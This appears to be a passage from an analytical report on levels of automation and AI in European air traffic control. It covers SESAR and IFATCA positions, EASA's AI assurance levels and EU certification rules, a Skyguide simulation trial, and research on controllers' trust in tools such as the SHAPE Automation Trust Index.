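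The white paper otherwise strongly favours automation. The group wanted SESAR to explore better conflict detection, instant what-if functions, protection against runway incursions, and automated management of arrivals at Europe's five busiest airports. It also wanted to relieve controllers of "house-keeping tasks", such as telling crews to change frequency. It drew three requirements from the history of cockpit automation: software developed to a suitable level of assurance, data of known quality, and procedures supported by training. It acknowledged that cockpit automation had brought new risks as well as benefits.

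The group didn't define primacy, so it is unclear whether levels 3 and 4 satisfy the condition. If primacy means that a controller must make or approve every decision, neither level does, because the software selects and acts without approval. That definition would be hard to reconcile with the group's wish to automate frequency changes, unless it allows a controller to approve a whole class of actions in advance.

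More modestly, controller primacy can mean that the controller's decision prevails whenever it conflicts with the software's. Level 3 can meet this condition, since the controller chooses what to delegate and can override the result, but only if the controller can see what the software is about to do and has time to object. A function that acted within seconds of deciding would satisfy the definition of level 3 without giving the controller any real primacy.

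Level 4 is also formally compatible with the white paper, because any intervention returns the system to level 3. But a controller who doesn't know about a decision cannot disagree with it. The Joint Undertaking also wants automation in certain phases of flight to manage "both nominal and non-nominal situations". At level 4, this would leave the controller out of some abnormal situations, where the white paper's signatories most wanted a human to decide. On balance, level 3 is compatible with the white paper if its designers allow enough time, and level 4 is compatible only for tasks where an unnoticed mistake would do little harm.

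Pilots' organisations have since taken a firmer line on AI. In *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025), the European association (ECA) and the international federation (IFALPA) insist that AI must support pilots without replacing them, and that humans must retain full control and accountability in all operations.

### IFATCA's alternative to levels

The basis of IFATCA's general policy on automation dates from a 1991 conference. IFATCA reviewed the policy clause by clause in its *Review of Automation Policies* (2024) and kept the requirement that tools let the controller "retain complete control of the control task". This is meant to let controllers intervene in situations the system's designers did not plan for. It is hard to describe a controller with partial authority, let alone limited authority, as having complete control.

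IFATCA's policy on AI is stricter. *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (IFATCA, 2025) quotes it as saying that AI-based systems should only support decisions and must not replace the controller's own. This would keep AI out of levels 3 and 4. The Joint Undertaking thinks simple tasks can reach high levels of automation without AI, but more complex ones will need it. The two bodies therefore disagree mainly about complex tasks, such as resolving conflicts, and perhaps hardly at all about simple ones, such as frequency changes.

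IFATCA's guidance document *Joint Cognitive Human Machine Systems* (2024) goes further and advises against using automation levels and taxonomies at all. It borrows Erik Hollnagel and David Woods's idea of a joint cognitive system, in which people and technology form one unit and are assessed on how well they perform together. A designer who follows this approach would start by asking what controllers need to stay in control of the traffic, would use technology to strengthen their abilities, and would divide tasks between human and machine only afterwards, if at all. In one chapter, the document promises a new definition of levels of automation but offers this approach instead.

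IFATCA objects to the SESAR matrix because its scale ends in full automation, which the federation takes to be the goal. This objection is unfair, since Save warned providers against choosing too high a level. It fits the 2020 Master Plan better, because that plan's top level had no human operator and the Joint Undertaking uses its scale to set targets. It fits the 2025 edition less well, because that edition dropped the top level.

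Another of IFATCA's criticisms does apply to the 2025 edition. The guidance describes a "left-over" strategy, in which designers automate whatever they can and leave the remaining tasks to people. Those tasks tend to be urgent and complex, and they fall to someone who has had little part in events so far. In the Joint Undertaking's vision, humans will perform only the tasks that are too complex for automation, which closely matches the left-over strategy. The Joint Undertaking plans to involve the workforce in design from the early stages and to test systems with their users, which may produce better tools, but controllers would still get the left-over tasks.

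This reflects a disagreement about how predictable air traffic is. IFATCA holds that automation in the strict sense is possible only where someone fully controls the context or the inputs, and that nobody can do this in aviation. Level 4's predefined scope is meant to mark out a part of the work where such control is possible. Its success depends on whether software can recognise when a situation has left that scope, including situations its designers never imagined. This seems achievable for frequency changes and much harder for a dozen aircraft avoiding thunderstorms. IFATCA supports its view with theory and its members' experience, not with trials that compare levels of automation. It also has an interest in the outcome, since it represents controllers and lists possible job losses among the effects of automation.

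Under the guidance, only people may decide how to delegate authority to technology, and only people bear responsibility for the consequences. Level 3 meets the first principle in the control room, because the supervisor decides what to hand over. At level 4, a person must still have set the scope, but that person may be a manager or an engineer who did so years before the flight.

IFATCA's *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) applies the approach to AI tools. These should add to the information available and offer recommendations with explanations, while controllers and supervisors remain in charge of strategy and final decisions. Levels 1 and 2 could meet this description, but a system that acts silently could not. The working group also suspects that research expectations of AI for separating aircraft are too ambitious, and sees more potential in prediction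 and in processing speech and images. It gives no test results for this judgement.

IFATCA wants responsibility to follow authority. The 2026 report argues that controllers cannot reasonably be held fully responsible for the errors of opaque software whose design they could not influence, and that designers, manufacturers, regulators and service providers should share responsibility according to their actual control and knowledge. The federation's general policy is already that a controller should not be liable if an automated system's resolution advisory leads to a loss of separation. The 2025 working paper adds that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool until it is clear who is liable.

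The AI policy also requires a controller's responsibility to shrink proportionately as the level of automation rises and the controller's ability to intervene falls. A court or an employer applying this rule would have to determine the level of automation at the time of an incident. IFATCA's own guidance advises against using levels, so it provides no scale for doing this.

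## What makes a higher level permissible

These scales describe automation but do not authorise its use. The SESAR Joint Undertaking wants some phases of flight to reach Master Plan level 4 by 2045, but a control centre that installs such a system will still have to show that it is safe. What the centre must show, and to whom, depends on European aviation law and partly on how the software works.

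Suppose the crew of an aircraft cruising at flight level 340 asks to climb to 380. Software predicts the climb, finds no conflict with other traffic and sends the clearance over the data link without asking the controller. In the SESAR matrix, this is at least C4 for the decision and D5 or D6 for execution, depending on whether the controller can modify the climb or only interrupt it. On the Master Plan scale, it is level 3 if the controller has given this flight to the software and can override it, and level 4 if the software acts without informing the controller.

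The function looks like a good candidate for automation because a controller who receives such a request in empty airspace has little to decide. But the software must first determine that there is no conflict. Most of the tests concern whether it does this correctly and what happens when it is wrong.

### The human performance assessment

SESAR projects mature in stages. In V1 researchers define an idea, in V2 they check that it is feasible, and in V3 they test a pre-industrial version under realistic conditions. Throughout, a human performance assessment examines how the idea would affect its users.

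The assessment has four steps. First, assessors describe how controllers work now and what the tool would change. Second, they list the claims that must be true for the tool to work as intended, and the issues that could make each claim false. Third, they test these, often in simulations. Fourth, they record which issues remain open and judge whether the project is ready to move on.

In June 2022, the Swiss provider Skyguide hosted a V3 trial of a tool called attention guidance. The assessment is in the SESAR Joint Undertaking's *D4.2.020-PJ.10-W2-96 AG-TRL6-Final TS-IRS-Part IV-HPAR* (2023). The tool fades flights on the screen that are unlikely to need an instruction, so the controller can concentrate on the others. It prompts the controller when a faded flight needs a routine action, such as a transfer to the next sector or the start of its descent. It restores the flight to view with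 an alert if the flight declares an emergency or will pass within 20 nautical miles of another aircraft while crossing its level.

The clearance software would make a similar judgement about which flights are free of conflict, so the trial is useful evidence for the example. However, the software would then issue the instruction itself, whereas attention guidance changes only the display.

Controllers worked simulated traffic based on real flights in Geneva's upper airspace, with and without the tool. With it, they reported less clutter on the screen and said they forgot about faded flights, as intended. After one very busy run without the tool, they said they would normally split the sector under such a load, and they asked to try the scenario, which they took to be new, with the tool. They had already worked the same traffic with the tool eight runs earlier, and nobody had mentioned splitting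 the sector then.

This result is both a success and a warning, because controllers who accept more traffic when a tool makes it feel manageable may be overwhelmed if the tool fails. The assessors recognised this danger but did not test a tool failure. They also did not test bad weather, when aircraft start to deviate and every flight in the sector can become relevant at once. They did test emergencies, which the controllers handled well, but the eye-tracking equipment could not show how quickly they reacted.

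The assessors could also compare eye-tracking data for only three pairs of runs, partly because one controller had turned to discuss the tool with a colleague and the software could not process the recording. In all three pairs, controllers looked at individual items inside the sector for longer with the tool, averaging 0.38 seconds instead of 0.22 in one pair. In two pairs, they also concentrated on a smaller area of the screen. These results fit the tool's purpose but do not show that controllers were looking at the right aircraft, a question the assessors left for later work.

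Nine of the fourteen issues remained open, and the evidence for closing some of the others was weak. One of the closed issues was whether the algorithm kept to its parameters, such as the separation minima. The assessors closed it because the controllers, four of whom answered the relevant questionnaire, had rated the system as accurate. But controllers who have forgotten about the faded flights would have difficulty noticing that the software had faded the wrong one. Checking the algorithm's output against the recorded tracks would have been a better test.

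The assessors set no threshold for workload, leaving the acceptable amount of effort to be decided in later work. In the V3 checklist, they answered "no" when asked whether users had tested the tool in sufficiently realistic conditions, including degraded ones, but "yes" when asked whether they had assessed the benefits and issues well enough for V3.

Members of the project made these judgements. Human factors staff at NATS wrote the assessment, and Skyguide, HungaroControl, Leonardo and the software company Skysoft reviewed it and approved it for submission to the Joint Undertaking. Internal review is normal in research, and the assessors were open about most of the gaps, but it is not independent approval.

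A trial of the clearance software would need to measure how often the software clears a climb that conflicts with other traffic, and whether the controller notices in time. It would also need to include a software failure while several aircraft are climbing. The controller would then have to work out which aircraft were climbing, and to what level, from clearances the software had given.

### Approval of the change and of the equipment

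Under Regulation 2017/373, a provider that wants to change its functional system, meaning its equipment, procedures and people taken together, must notify the competent authority and produce a documented argument that the change is acceptably safe. Good results in a SESAR trial may persuade a provider to buy a tool, but the provider must still meet these requirements before using it.

The provider sets specific, verifiable safety criteria for the change. Meeting them should normally mean that the system will be at least as safe as before, but the provider may accept a permanent reduction in safety if it can justify this by other benefits. The safety argument must cover how people, procedures and equipment interact. It must also cover the planned degraded modes of operation, which the Skyguide trial left out.

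The authority reviews only some changes. It must review a change if the argument for it is likely to be complex or unfamiliar to the provider and the possible consequences are severe enough to make the combination significant. The provider cannot put a change selected for review into service until the authority approves it. Clearance software would almost certainly require review, because few providers have experience of arguing that a machine may clear aircraft by itself, and a wrong clearance could put two aircraft on a collision course.

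This procedure applies at every level of automation. A provider could fail to justify a level 1 tool that distracts controllers, or succeed in justifying a level 4 function in a quiet sector. Delegation is also limited because, under the rules of the air, a controller can never hand responsibility for separation to software. The provider would therefore have to explain how a controller can be responsible for a climb that the software cleared without the controller seeing it.

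The equipment needs its own approval. Under Regulation 2023/1768, EASA certifies equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots or helps to separate aircraft. An approved design organisation may declare compliance for some other equipment, and the rest needs only a simpler statement of compliance. The clearance software would need EASA's certificate because it separates aircraft and communicates with their crews. The manufacturer would have to show that the design meets EASA's detailed specifications.

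These specifications are still changing. EASA's *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* include two proposals from late 2025 to update the specifications and guidance for ground equipment, and EASA's *European Plan for Aviation Safety (EPAS)* (2026) schedules another round of guidance. The plan also adds a task to clarify the separate roles of national supervisory authorities and national competent authorities under Regulation 2017/373.

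Even if EASA has certified the software, the provider must still show that it is safe in the particular sector of its airspace where it would be used. The same product might be safe over the sea, where most aircraft cruise at a constant altitude, but unsafe above a group of airports, where many are climbing and descending.

### EASA's levels of AI

If the clearance software learned from data, the assessors would face an additional problem. Engineers normally derive a program's behaviour from written requirements and check each part against them. EASA (2026) explains in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that this method may not fully work for machine-learning software, whose performance depends heavily on its training data. Such software can also be sensitive to changes in operating conditions, data quality or the model itself.

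EASA classifies AI according to how much the human hands over. Level 0 is for AI that analyses information in the background, with no direct user and no link to a decision. There are six levels above it:

| EASA level | What the AI does | What the human does | Closest Master Plan level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Helps the user to take in and analyse information | Makes every decision | 0 |
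| 1B, decision assistance | Helps the user to choose a decision or action | Makes every decision | 1 |
| 2A, cooperation | Selects and carries out actions to help the user reach a goal | Directs the AI and can override it at any moment | 2 |
| 2B, collaboration | Selects and carries out actions towards a goal it shares with the user | Works alongside the AI and can override it at any moment | 3 |
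| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Oversees from a distance and intervenes when alerted | 4 |
| 3B, unsupervised automation | Decides and acts with full authority | Takes no part during the operation | None |

The descriptions of levels 2 and 3 follow EASA's latest draft guidance, as summarised in mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post about the draft's opening chapters. The definitions compared in the last column match only approximately.

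At level 2B, the human and the AI share an understanding of the situation and communicate about it, while at 2A the AI works more like a tool that the user applies to a task. The human can override the AI at any moment at both levels.

This distinction fits the Master Plan poorly. A controller might tell the clearance software to bring six aircraft to their requested flight levels. Because the controller sets the goal, this is arguably 2A. But nobody approves the individual clearances, so in the Master Plan it is level 3, which the table pairs with 2B.

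At level 3, the AI's authority no longer depends on a person watching it. For 3A, EASA's draft introduces remote oversight, in which a person intervenes only after an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent system imitates a watchful human. According to mefby, EASA designed both to satisfy Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight. Remote oversight could meet that requirement if the alert comes early enough. It is harder to see how delegated oversight could, unless the people who set the system's limits beforehand count as the human overseers.

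Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, distinguishes 3A from 3B more simply in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. He says humans can override the AI's decisions at 3A but not at 3B. The two accounts classify a system differently if someone could override it but nobody is watching it.

### What each AI level requires

The evidence an applicant needs depends on the level of AI and on how much harm a failure could do. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) lists EASA's four building blocks: an analysis of trustworthiness, assurance of the AI, human factors, and mitigation of safety risks. According to mefby, the applicant always completes the first in full by describing the AI and assessing its safety, security and ethics. The depth of the other three varies. For air traffic systems, EASA sets a software assurance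 level that reflects the severity of a failure.

To assure machine-learned software, EASA extends the usual V-shaped development process, in which engineers work down from requirements to code and back up through testing. It adds a second V for the data and training, forming a W. The developer defines the conditions the AI must handle and shows that the data represent them. The developer must also show that the model works on cases that were not in its training data.

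For the clearance software, the data would have to include slow climbs by heavy aircraft, strong winds and detours around storms. The developer could omit the detours by excluding storms from the software's scope, but the software would then have to recognise a storm and stop issuing clearances.

The demands on the human side also grow with the level. At level 1, the controller needs to understand the advice well enough to reject it when it is wrong. At level 2, the applicant must also show that the controller can follow what the AI is doing, override it and recover. EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. At level 3, the applicant must control the risks of operating with little or no direct oversight, so more depends on the alert. The Skyguide controllers forgot about faded flights after a few runs, which suggests that controllers would also forget about flights cleared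 by software.

EASA also proposes two limits that apply regardless of the evidence. It told Halldale that it would initially cap how critical an AI system may be, and would not let safety-related AI keep learning in service. Developers would instead train a new version offline and introduce it as a controlled change. Clearance software can easily meet the second limit, but the first could exclude it, depending on how severe a wrong clearance is rated in the safety assessment.

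Under the latest draft, as mefby describes it, an applicant who demonstrates that an AI system makes operations safer overall could receive a one-level reduction in the required assurance, except where failure would be catastrophic. Clearance software might qualify by reducing controllers' mistakes, but presumably not by saving fuel through earlier climbs.

### Which rules are in force

Most of the AI framework is not yet law. This was the position in late 2026:

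| Rule or guidance | Status | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation 2017/373 | In force | Safety of changes to a provider's system, with or without AI |
| Regulation 2023/1768 | In force | Approval of ground equipment |
| AI Act | In force since August 2024, with obligations phased in | Reaches air traffic control through aviation rules |
| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Guidance from March 2024, not binding | Machine learning at levels 1 and 2 |
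| NPA 2025-07 | Draft from November 2025 | General specifications for trustworthy AI at levels 1 and 2 |
| Second AI proposal | Planned for 2026 | Links those specifications to the rules for each aviation domain |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft guidance from June 2026, not binding | Adds level 3 and further kinds of AI |

The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems apply to air traffic control indirectly. Article 108 amends the aviation Basic Regulation so that future aviation rules must take those requirements into account, as EASA's *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023) anticipated when the Act was still a proposal. EASA then has to turn the requirements into something a provider or manufacturer can comply with.

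NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment, is the first step. It sets out general specifications for the whole of aviation and covers data-driven AI at levels 1 and 2, as Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reported when the three-month consultation opened. EASA's *Terms of Reference for rulemaking task RMT.0742* also list existing rules EASA intends to amend, including Regulations 2017/373 and 2023/1768 and the rules for controllers' licences.

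The second proposal is meant to make those connections. EASA planned it for 2026, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). It was not on EASA's list of proposals at the end of May, and EASA did not mention it in its September paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities.

EASA's work on level 3 is less advanced. The comment period for its draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03, closed on 12 August 2026, and EASA calls the draft a "vector of exploration". It also covers reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, and symbolic AI, which reasons from an explicit store of knowledge. Clearance software that learned from data would therefore fall under draft specifications at level 2 but only under draft guidance at level 3A.

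EASA's concept papers are non-binding guidance, but EASA can make their contents binding on a particular applicant. By 2023, it was already applying the first two to certification projects through special conditions, which are requirements it sets for a product with features that existing standards don't cover. A manufacturer of clearance software would probably have to negotiate such requirements rather than follow a published standard.

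EASA regards this kind of function as a realistic use of AI. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists conflict detection and resolution among its air traffic examples. However, Mitchell says that EASA expects no approvals for level 2 or 3A before 2035, or for 3B before 2050. If that is right, the Joint Undertaking's target of Master Plan level 2 by 2035 leaves no room for delay where the software relies on AI.

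The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots and insists on full human control, warned in Halldale against rules that could grant AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical work. On this principle, clearance software would be unacceptable at level 2B as well as at 3A, however good the evidence. Under EASA's framework, by contrast, acceptability depends on evidence and risk.

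### One certification method or two

A manufacturer could avoid the AI framework by writing the clearance function as conventional software, with fixed rules and a physical model of the climb. The function would have the same authority over the same aircraft, and a wrong clearance would be just as dangerous.

This is a good reason to want one certification method for both kinds of software, and HUCAN, a SESAR research project, is developing one. Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues argue in *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation* that certifiers should judge a system by the functions it performs and the risks it poses, not by the technique used to build it. They add that all automated systems share some problems, such as explaining their output to users.

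They also point out that traditional safety analysis has trouble with problems that arise while every component is working, as well as with AI. Methods such as fault trees trace what happens when a component breaks. But the software might clear a climb correctly by its own rules while the controller, unaware of the clearance, turns another aircraft into the climbing aircraft's path. Lanzi and colleagues found that even the newer approaches to certification tend to treat trust and accountability as principles, with too few requirements that anyone can test or enforce.

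The cockpit association supports part of this argument. It wants AI certified to the same standards as any other aviation system and does not accept the label "AI" as an excuse for less control or understanding.

The main objection to a single checklist is that learned software needs evidence about its training data, which conventional software does not. The checklist would either require this evidence for software that has no training data or omit the evidence that matters most for learned software. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that even EASA's W-shaped process may not be enough for learned software, and it uses an extended version of that process.

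In their work for HUCAN, Lanzi and colleagues want the level of automation to guide certification, but when they applied the SESAR and EASA scales to four cases, they found it unclear how to classify some functions, particularly decision support and prediction. If the required evidence depends on the level, an applicant has a reason to argue for the lower one. Lanzi and colleagues also recommend tailoring certification to each use and location, which is sensible but could remove much of the efficiency gained from a common method.

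A common method for conventional and learned software seems right for questions about authority. Whether the controller can see a climb before it starts, who can stop it, and what happens if the system fails halfway do not depend on how the manufacturer wrote the code. A common method seems wrong for questions about how the software works, because the two kinds need different evidence that their predictions are accurate. The manufacturer can trace a bad prediction by conventional software to a rule or an assumption about aircraft performance, but for learned software it must show that the climbs in the training data resemble those in the sector where the provider will use it.

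## Trust and confidence in a tool

Controllers may ignore a tool even after their provider has satisfied its authority that the tool is safe. Eurocontrol's SHAPE researchers therefore wanted to measure controllers' trust while a tool was still in simulation and its designers could change it. They built a questionnaire, the SHAPE Automation Trust Index (SATI), and tried it out in late 2000. The controllers' objections to its wording were more informative than their scores.

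### What SHAPE means by trust

SHAPE defines trust as the extent to which a user is willing to act on the information, recommendations, actions and decisions of a computer-based tool. Kelly adapted this from Madsen and Gregor's 2000 definition, which was written for artificially intelligent decision aids. SHAPE dropped the reference to AI and added "information" so that the definition would also cover STCA and MTCD. It also dropped their requirement that the user be "confident in" the tool.

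Under this definition, trust is a property of the person using the tool and is separate from the tool's reliability. A planning controller who accepts an aircraft at flight level 380 because MTCD shows no conflict at that level is trusting the tool, whether or not its prediction is right.

Kelly lists twelve dimensions of trust from earlier research: predictability, dependability, faith, reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention (whether the tool makes clear what it is about to do), usefulness, competence, self-confidence and reputation. Faith comes from a 1985 model of trust between couples and close friends, and means belief that goes beyond the evidence so far. Self-confidence is on the list because people compare a tool's ability with their own. A controller may trust MTCD and still work out a conflict by hand because they expect to do it better.

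### The questionnaire

The SHAPE researchers considered several existing scales. They rejected one by Jian, Bisantz and Drury because it contained statements such as "The system is deceptive", which might raise suspicions that controllers did not already have. They preferred Madsen and Gregor's scale, which has 25 statements, five each on the system's reliability, its technical competence, how understandable it is, the user's faith in it and the user's personal attachment to it.

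Kelly and three co-authors describe in a companion volume how they turned this into SATI. They chose seven factors that seemed to suit air traffic control: reliability, accuracy, understanding, faith, liking, familiarity and robustness. Controllers marked their overall trust in the system on a line from 0 to 100% before the day's simulation runs. After the runs, they rated the tool from −5 to +5 on each factor and ranked the factors by importance. They also gave separate percentages for their trust in the tool, the simulated system, their colleagues, the pilots and themselves, then marked their overall trust again.

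Faith was an odd thing to include in a measure of controllers' trust. On Madsen and Gregor's scale, users show faith by agreeing that when they are unsure, they believe the system rather than themselves. A controller who agreed would get a higher trust score for a habit that could cause an accident. Two former UK controllers whom the researchers consulted wanted the question removed because they saw no place in air traffic control for faith in the unknown.

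### Trust as yes or no

Two Irish and two Romanian controllers tried the first version of the form in November 2000, at Eurocontrol's experimental centre near Paris, during a simulation called CORA1 that included MTCD, STCA and other aids. They completed the form but had trouble ranking the factors, and "accuracy" and "reliability" seemed identical to them.

In December, twenty Scandinavian and German controllers tried a revised version in another simulation, FRAP5. They worked without MTCD on the first day and with it on the second. Technical faults had disrupted the simulation the week before, so trust was low from the start. The low scores suggest that SATI is sensitive to unreliability, but they don't distinguish distrust of MTCD from distrust of the simulator it ran on.

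The FRAP5 controllers protested that a "57% trust level" meant nothing to them, because they either trusted a tool or did not. On the third day the researchers gave them a supplementary questionnaire on the point. In it, 78% agreed that they either trust or do not trust automation, and 78% agreed that they have various degrees of confidence in it. At least 56% must have agreed with both statements. (78% is not a possible share of twenty answers, but 14 out of 18 would fit.)

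Whether these controllers would use a tool at all depended on their trust in it. To use it in a particular situation, they also needed confidence above a level based on experience.

This contradicted most earlier research, which came from simulated industrial plants. Muir and Moray had concluded in 1996 that trust can take any value between none and total. Lee and Moray had written equations for trust that predicted when plant operators would take over from the automation, and in some cases accounted for over 80% of the variation. Kelly and colleagues suggest that controllers use the word "confidence" for what researchers call trust.

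The 78% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. "I either trust, or I do not trust" is close to a logical truth, so people could agree with it whatever they thought about degrees of trust. The controllers had also discussed the question in two debriefings before answering. Language may also have affected their answers, since some European languages have a single word for trust and confidence. However, the two former UK controllers similarly said, independently, that controllers either use and trust a piece of equipment or do neither.

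*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) reports, from observations and interviews in two operations rooms, that UK controllers adjusted their reliance on tools case by case. They learned from experience and from colleagues which unusual cases needed a check, compared one tool with another when in doubt, and followed their training never to rely on tools alone. Their trust in colleagues also varied. They took more shortcuts with someone whose style they knew well and were more explicit and formal with someone newly qualified. *Trustworthy AI* (2025), another study of UK air traffic control, also treats trust in technology as a matter of degree.

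Much of this disagreement is about words. The varying reliance that Procter and Rouncefield call trust closely resembles what the FRAP5 controllers called confidence, and those controllers also admitted to monitoring some systems, pilots and colleagues more closely than others. Neville Moray, who reviewed the SHAPE work, proposed combining the two views using fuzzy sets, to which things can belong by degrees. An underlying quantity can then vary continuously while the outcome changes abruptly at some threshold.

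The distinction between trust and confidence matters more as software gains authority. A controller with moderate confidence in medium-term conflict detection (MTCD) can check its answer before acting on it. Software at Master Plan level 4 acts without informing the controller, who therefore has no answer to check and no use for a degree of confidence. The only decision left is whether to let the software run, and somebody else may have made it.

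### How reliable a tool has to be

In the same supplement, 56% of the controllers agreed that there was a minimum level of trust below which they would not use automation, and the figures they gave ranged from 99.95% to 100%. The other 44% could not define a minimum. When asked how often a tool could acceptably fail, controllers answered "never" or once in 100,000 interactions and, in terms of time, never or once a year.

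These answers don't fit together well. If 99.95% is a success rate, it allows 50 failures in 100,000 interactions, while the controllers' other answer allows only one. If controllers used a tool 100,000 times a year, one failure in 100,000 would match the once-a-year answer, but a 99.95% success rate would mean a failure almost every week.

The wording may explain some of the gap. In the main questionnaire, reliability meant the percentage of time that a tool is operational, so 99.95% leaves about four and a half hours a year out of service, which could be a single breakdown. The question was also about a minimum level of trust, but the researchers reported the answers as required reliability. One in 100,000 was the strictest option on the printed list apart from "never", so a controller who wanted one in a million would have had to write it in.

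A designer therefore could not use any of these figures as a specification. They do show that controllers were reluctant to accept any failure on paper. One reason, according to the former UK controllers, was that naming an acceptable failure rate would mean endorsing a system that may fail. Another controller pointed out that after a near-accident, a judge would ask why the controller had relied on an untrusted tool.

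In practice, controllers are more tolerant. One member of the FRAP5 group remarked that all systems fail from time to time and that trust then returns to its previous level immediately. Controllers also came to rely on STCA despite its known problems, and did not want to give it up. Moray advised asking controllers how many failures they had experienced in the previous month, to see whether their demands reflected experience or "wishful thinking". If a controller demanded perfection but had kept using a tool that failed three times that month, the three failures would be a better guide to what they would accept.

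### Which errors end trust

The FRAP5 controllers cared more about how a tool failed than how often. They were willing to keep trusting a tool that missed complex conflicts, such as two aircraft merging, but a single missed head-on conflict would end their trust.

This makes sense as a diagnosis. Two aircraft flying straight at each other are about the easiest case to predict, so a tool that misses them probably has a fault that could affect everything else it shows. Missing a complicated merge may only mean that the tool has reached its limits.

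It is a poorer guide to how much harm an error might do. Controllers would probably notice the head-on conflict without help, but they most need the tool for the complex one, which they are most likely to miss themselves. They also can't lose trust in the tool over an error they never notice. The former UK controllers similarly said that a hidden equipment fault is far more dangerous than an obvious one, because nobody knows to work around it.

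In a small 1998 simulation, Masalonis and colleagues found that controllers trusted an aid less after it missed a conflict than after it raised a false alarm. False alarms still annoy controllers, especially when the alarms are absurd. One FRAP5 controller mentioned an alert for two aircraft that would miss each other by sixty miles.

Sources agree less about whether lost trust comes back. Kelly writes in the SHAPE principles that experiments show "conclusively" that distrust is more resistant to change than trust. One comment in the controller interviews for an earlier European project was that a tool would never be trustworthy again if it failed. But "conclusively" is too strong, because Kelly's own literature review describes experiments in which trust recovered once the automation worked properly again, and Lee and Moray's equations gave weight only to the operator's last one or two experiences.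 Those experiments used simulated plants, where a fault has less serious consequences than a missed conflict might, so recovery could well be slower in a control room.

Distrust of one function can also spread to others in the same equipment. In Muir and Moray's plant, operators who saw a pump's display perform badly lost trust in the same pump's controls, which worked well, but not in separate, similar equipment. If the same happens with MTCD, a poor automatic alert could make controllers distrust a good what-if function in the same product. The FRAP5 controllers answered questions about a whole system, which may have hidden differences in their trust of individual tools, and the researchers concluded that each tool needed its own questionnaire.

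### Calibrated trust

SHAPE aimed for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches a tool's reliability. Controllers can over-trust an unreliable tool or under-trust a reliable one. Good training may therefore lower trust, and SHAPE's advice on introducing systems included teaching controllers when a tool is likely to be wrong.

Well-calibrated trust in a tool varies with the situation. For example, a well-calibrated controller would check MTCD more often when aircraft are climbing or descending. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students performed better with an automated aid when they knew the conditions in which it tended to make mistakes. The FRAP5 controllers wanted each tool to display how certain its answers were. Procter and Rouncefield similarly argue that AI interfaces should help controllers adjust their trust as they work, without leaving all the effort to them.

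Even well-calibrated trust has a drawback, because people watch a reliable system less. Researchers often call this complacency, but Moray disputed the label after reanalysing the best-known experiment, in which operators had missed automation faults. He found that the operators had probably divided their attention close to optimally, and that even optimal checking cannot catch every fault. If a system were perfectly reliable, the rational strategy would be never to check it.

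Moray and his colleagues call people "complacent" only if they check less often than the best strategy requires, and "sceptical" if they check more often. They think safety-critical work calls for some scepticism but do not say how much. Knowing how much would matter a great deal at Master Plan level 3, where the controller supervises software that is nearly always right.

A little evidence from air traffic control suggests that high trust can go with poorer situation awareness. *A Review of Situation Awareness Assessment Approaches in Aviation Environments* (2018) covers a study of twelve student controllers over a 16-week internship. One possible explanation of the study's results is that students with high trust scores became complacent and less aware of the traffic. A study of twelve students is weak evidence, but it is a reason not to assume that a higher trust score is better.

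When designers set a tool's sensitivity, they have to trade missed conflicts against false alarms. From experience with STCA, Kelly suggests that controllers will accept a false alarm rate of a few per cent if the tool never misses a real close conflict. STCA itself cannot meet that condition.

Kelly also doesn't specify what the few per cent is a percentage of, and two tools with "a false alarm rate of 3%" can differ greatly depending on the definition. Suppose a tool examines 1,000 pairs of aircraft during a shift and five are in real conflict. If it wrongly flags 3% of the harmless pairs, it raises about 30 false alarms and five correct ones, so roughly six alerts in seven are false. If instead 3% of its alerts are false, the controller may go several shifts without seeing a false alarm. Controllers could accept the second tool and switch off the first.

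### How well the index works

When Eurocontrol published SATI in 2003, nobody had shown that its scores were related to performance. The researchers had wanted to compare the scores with measures such as the amount of traffic handled, but CORA1 had too few controllers and FRAP5 had too many faults. There were also no norms, so no one could tell whether a score of 60% was high or low for a tool of that kind.

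For the comparison with behaviour, the researchers suggested counting how often controllers opened a tool's window. This count would not distinguish the controllers in FRAP5 who ignored MTCD because they distrusted it from those who ignored it because they did not find it useful. A controller can also leave a window open and pay no attention to it.

It is also unclear how far trust in a simulator carries over to real traffic. The former UK controllers thought the two were very different, because nobody dies in a simulation and controllers may make allowances there that they would not make at work. Moray had seen no difference in how UK military controllers worked with simulated and real aircraft, but controllers might work the same way in both and still rate their trust differently.

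The researchers proposed a simpler version, which they had not yet tested. It had a yes-or-no question about trust and a percentage scale for confidence. It also added usefulness and dropped faith. According to SKYbrary, Eurocontrol revised the index in 2007 to make it easier to use, improve its psychometric properties (how consistently and accurately it measures) and give better guidance on analysing the data.

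Amato, Felici and colleagues used an adapted form of the new questionnaire in *Trust Observations in Validation Exercises* (2011). Luca Save, who led the work on the SESAR matrix, was a co-author. Their version covered usefulness, reliability, accuracy, understanding, robustness and confidence, and gave scores from 0 to 6. It seems to have dropped the yes-or-no question, so the index now measures something closer to what the FRAP5 controllers called confidence.

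Amato and colleagues compared three set-ups in a simulation: current practice, a new advisory tool that left controllers some flexibility, and a more rigid version of that tool. Median trust was highest for current practice and lowest for the rigid set-up, and the differences were statistically significant. Scores for the flexible set-up rose over successive runs, while those for the rigid one fell. With the rigid set-up, controllers in the sector responsible for sequencing flights spent much longer talking to those in other sectors, apparently to work around the tool's limitations.

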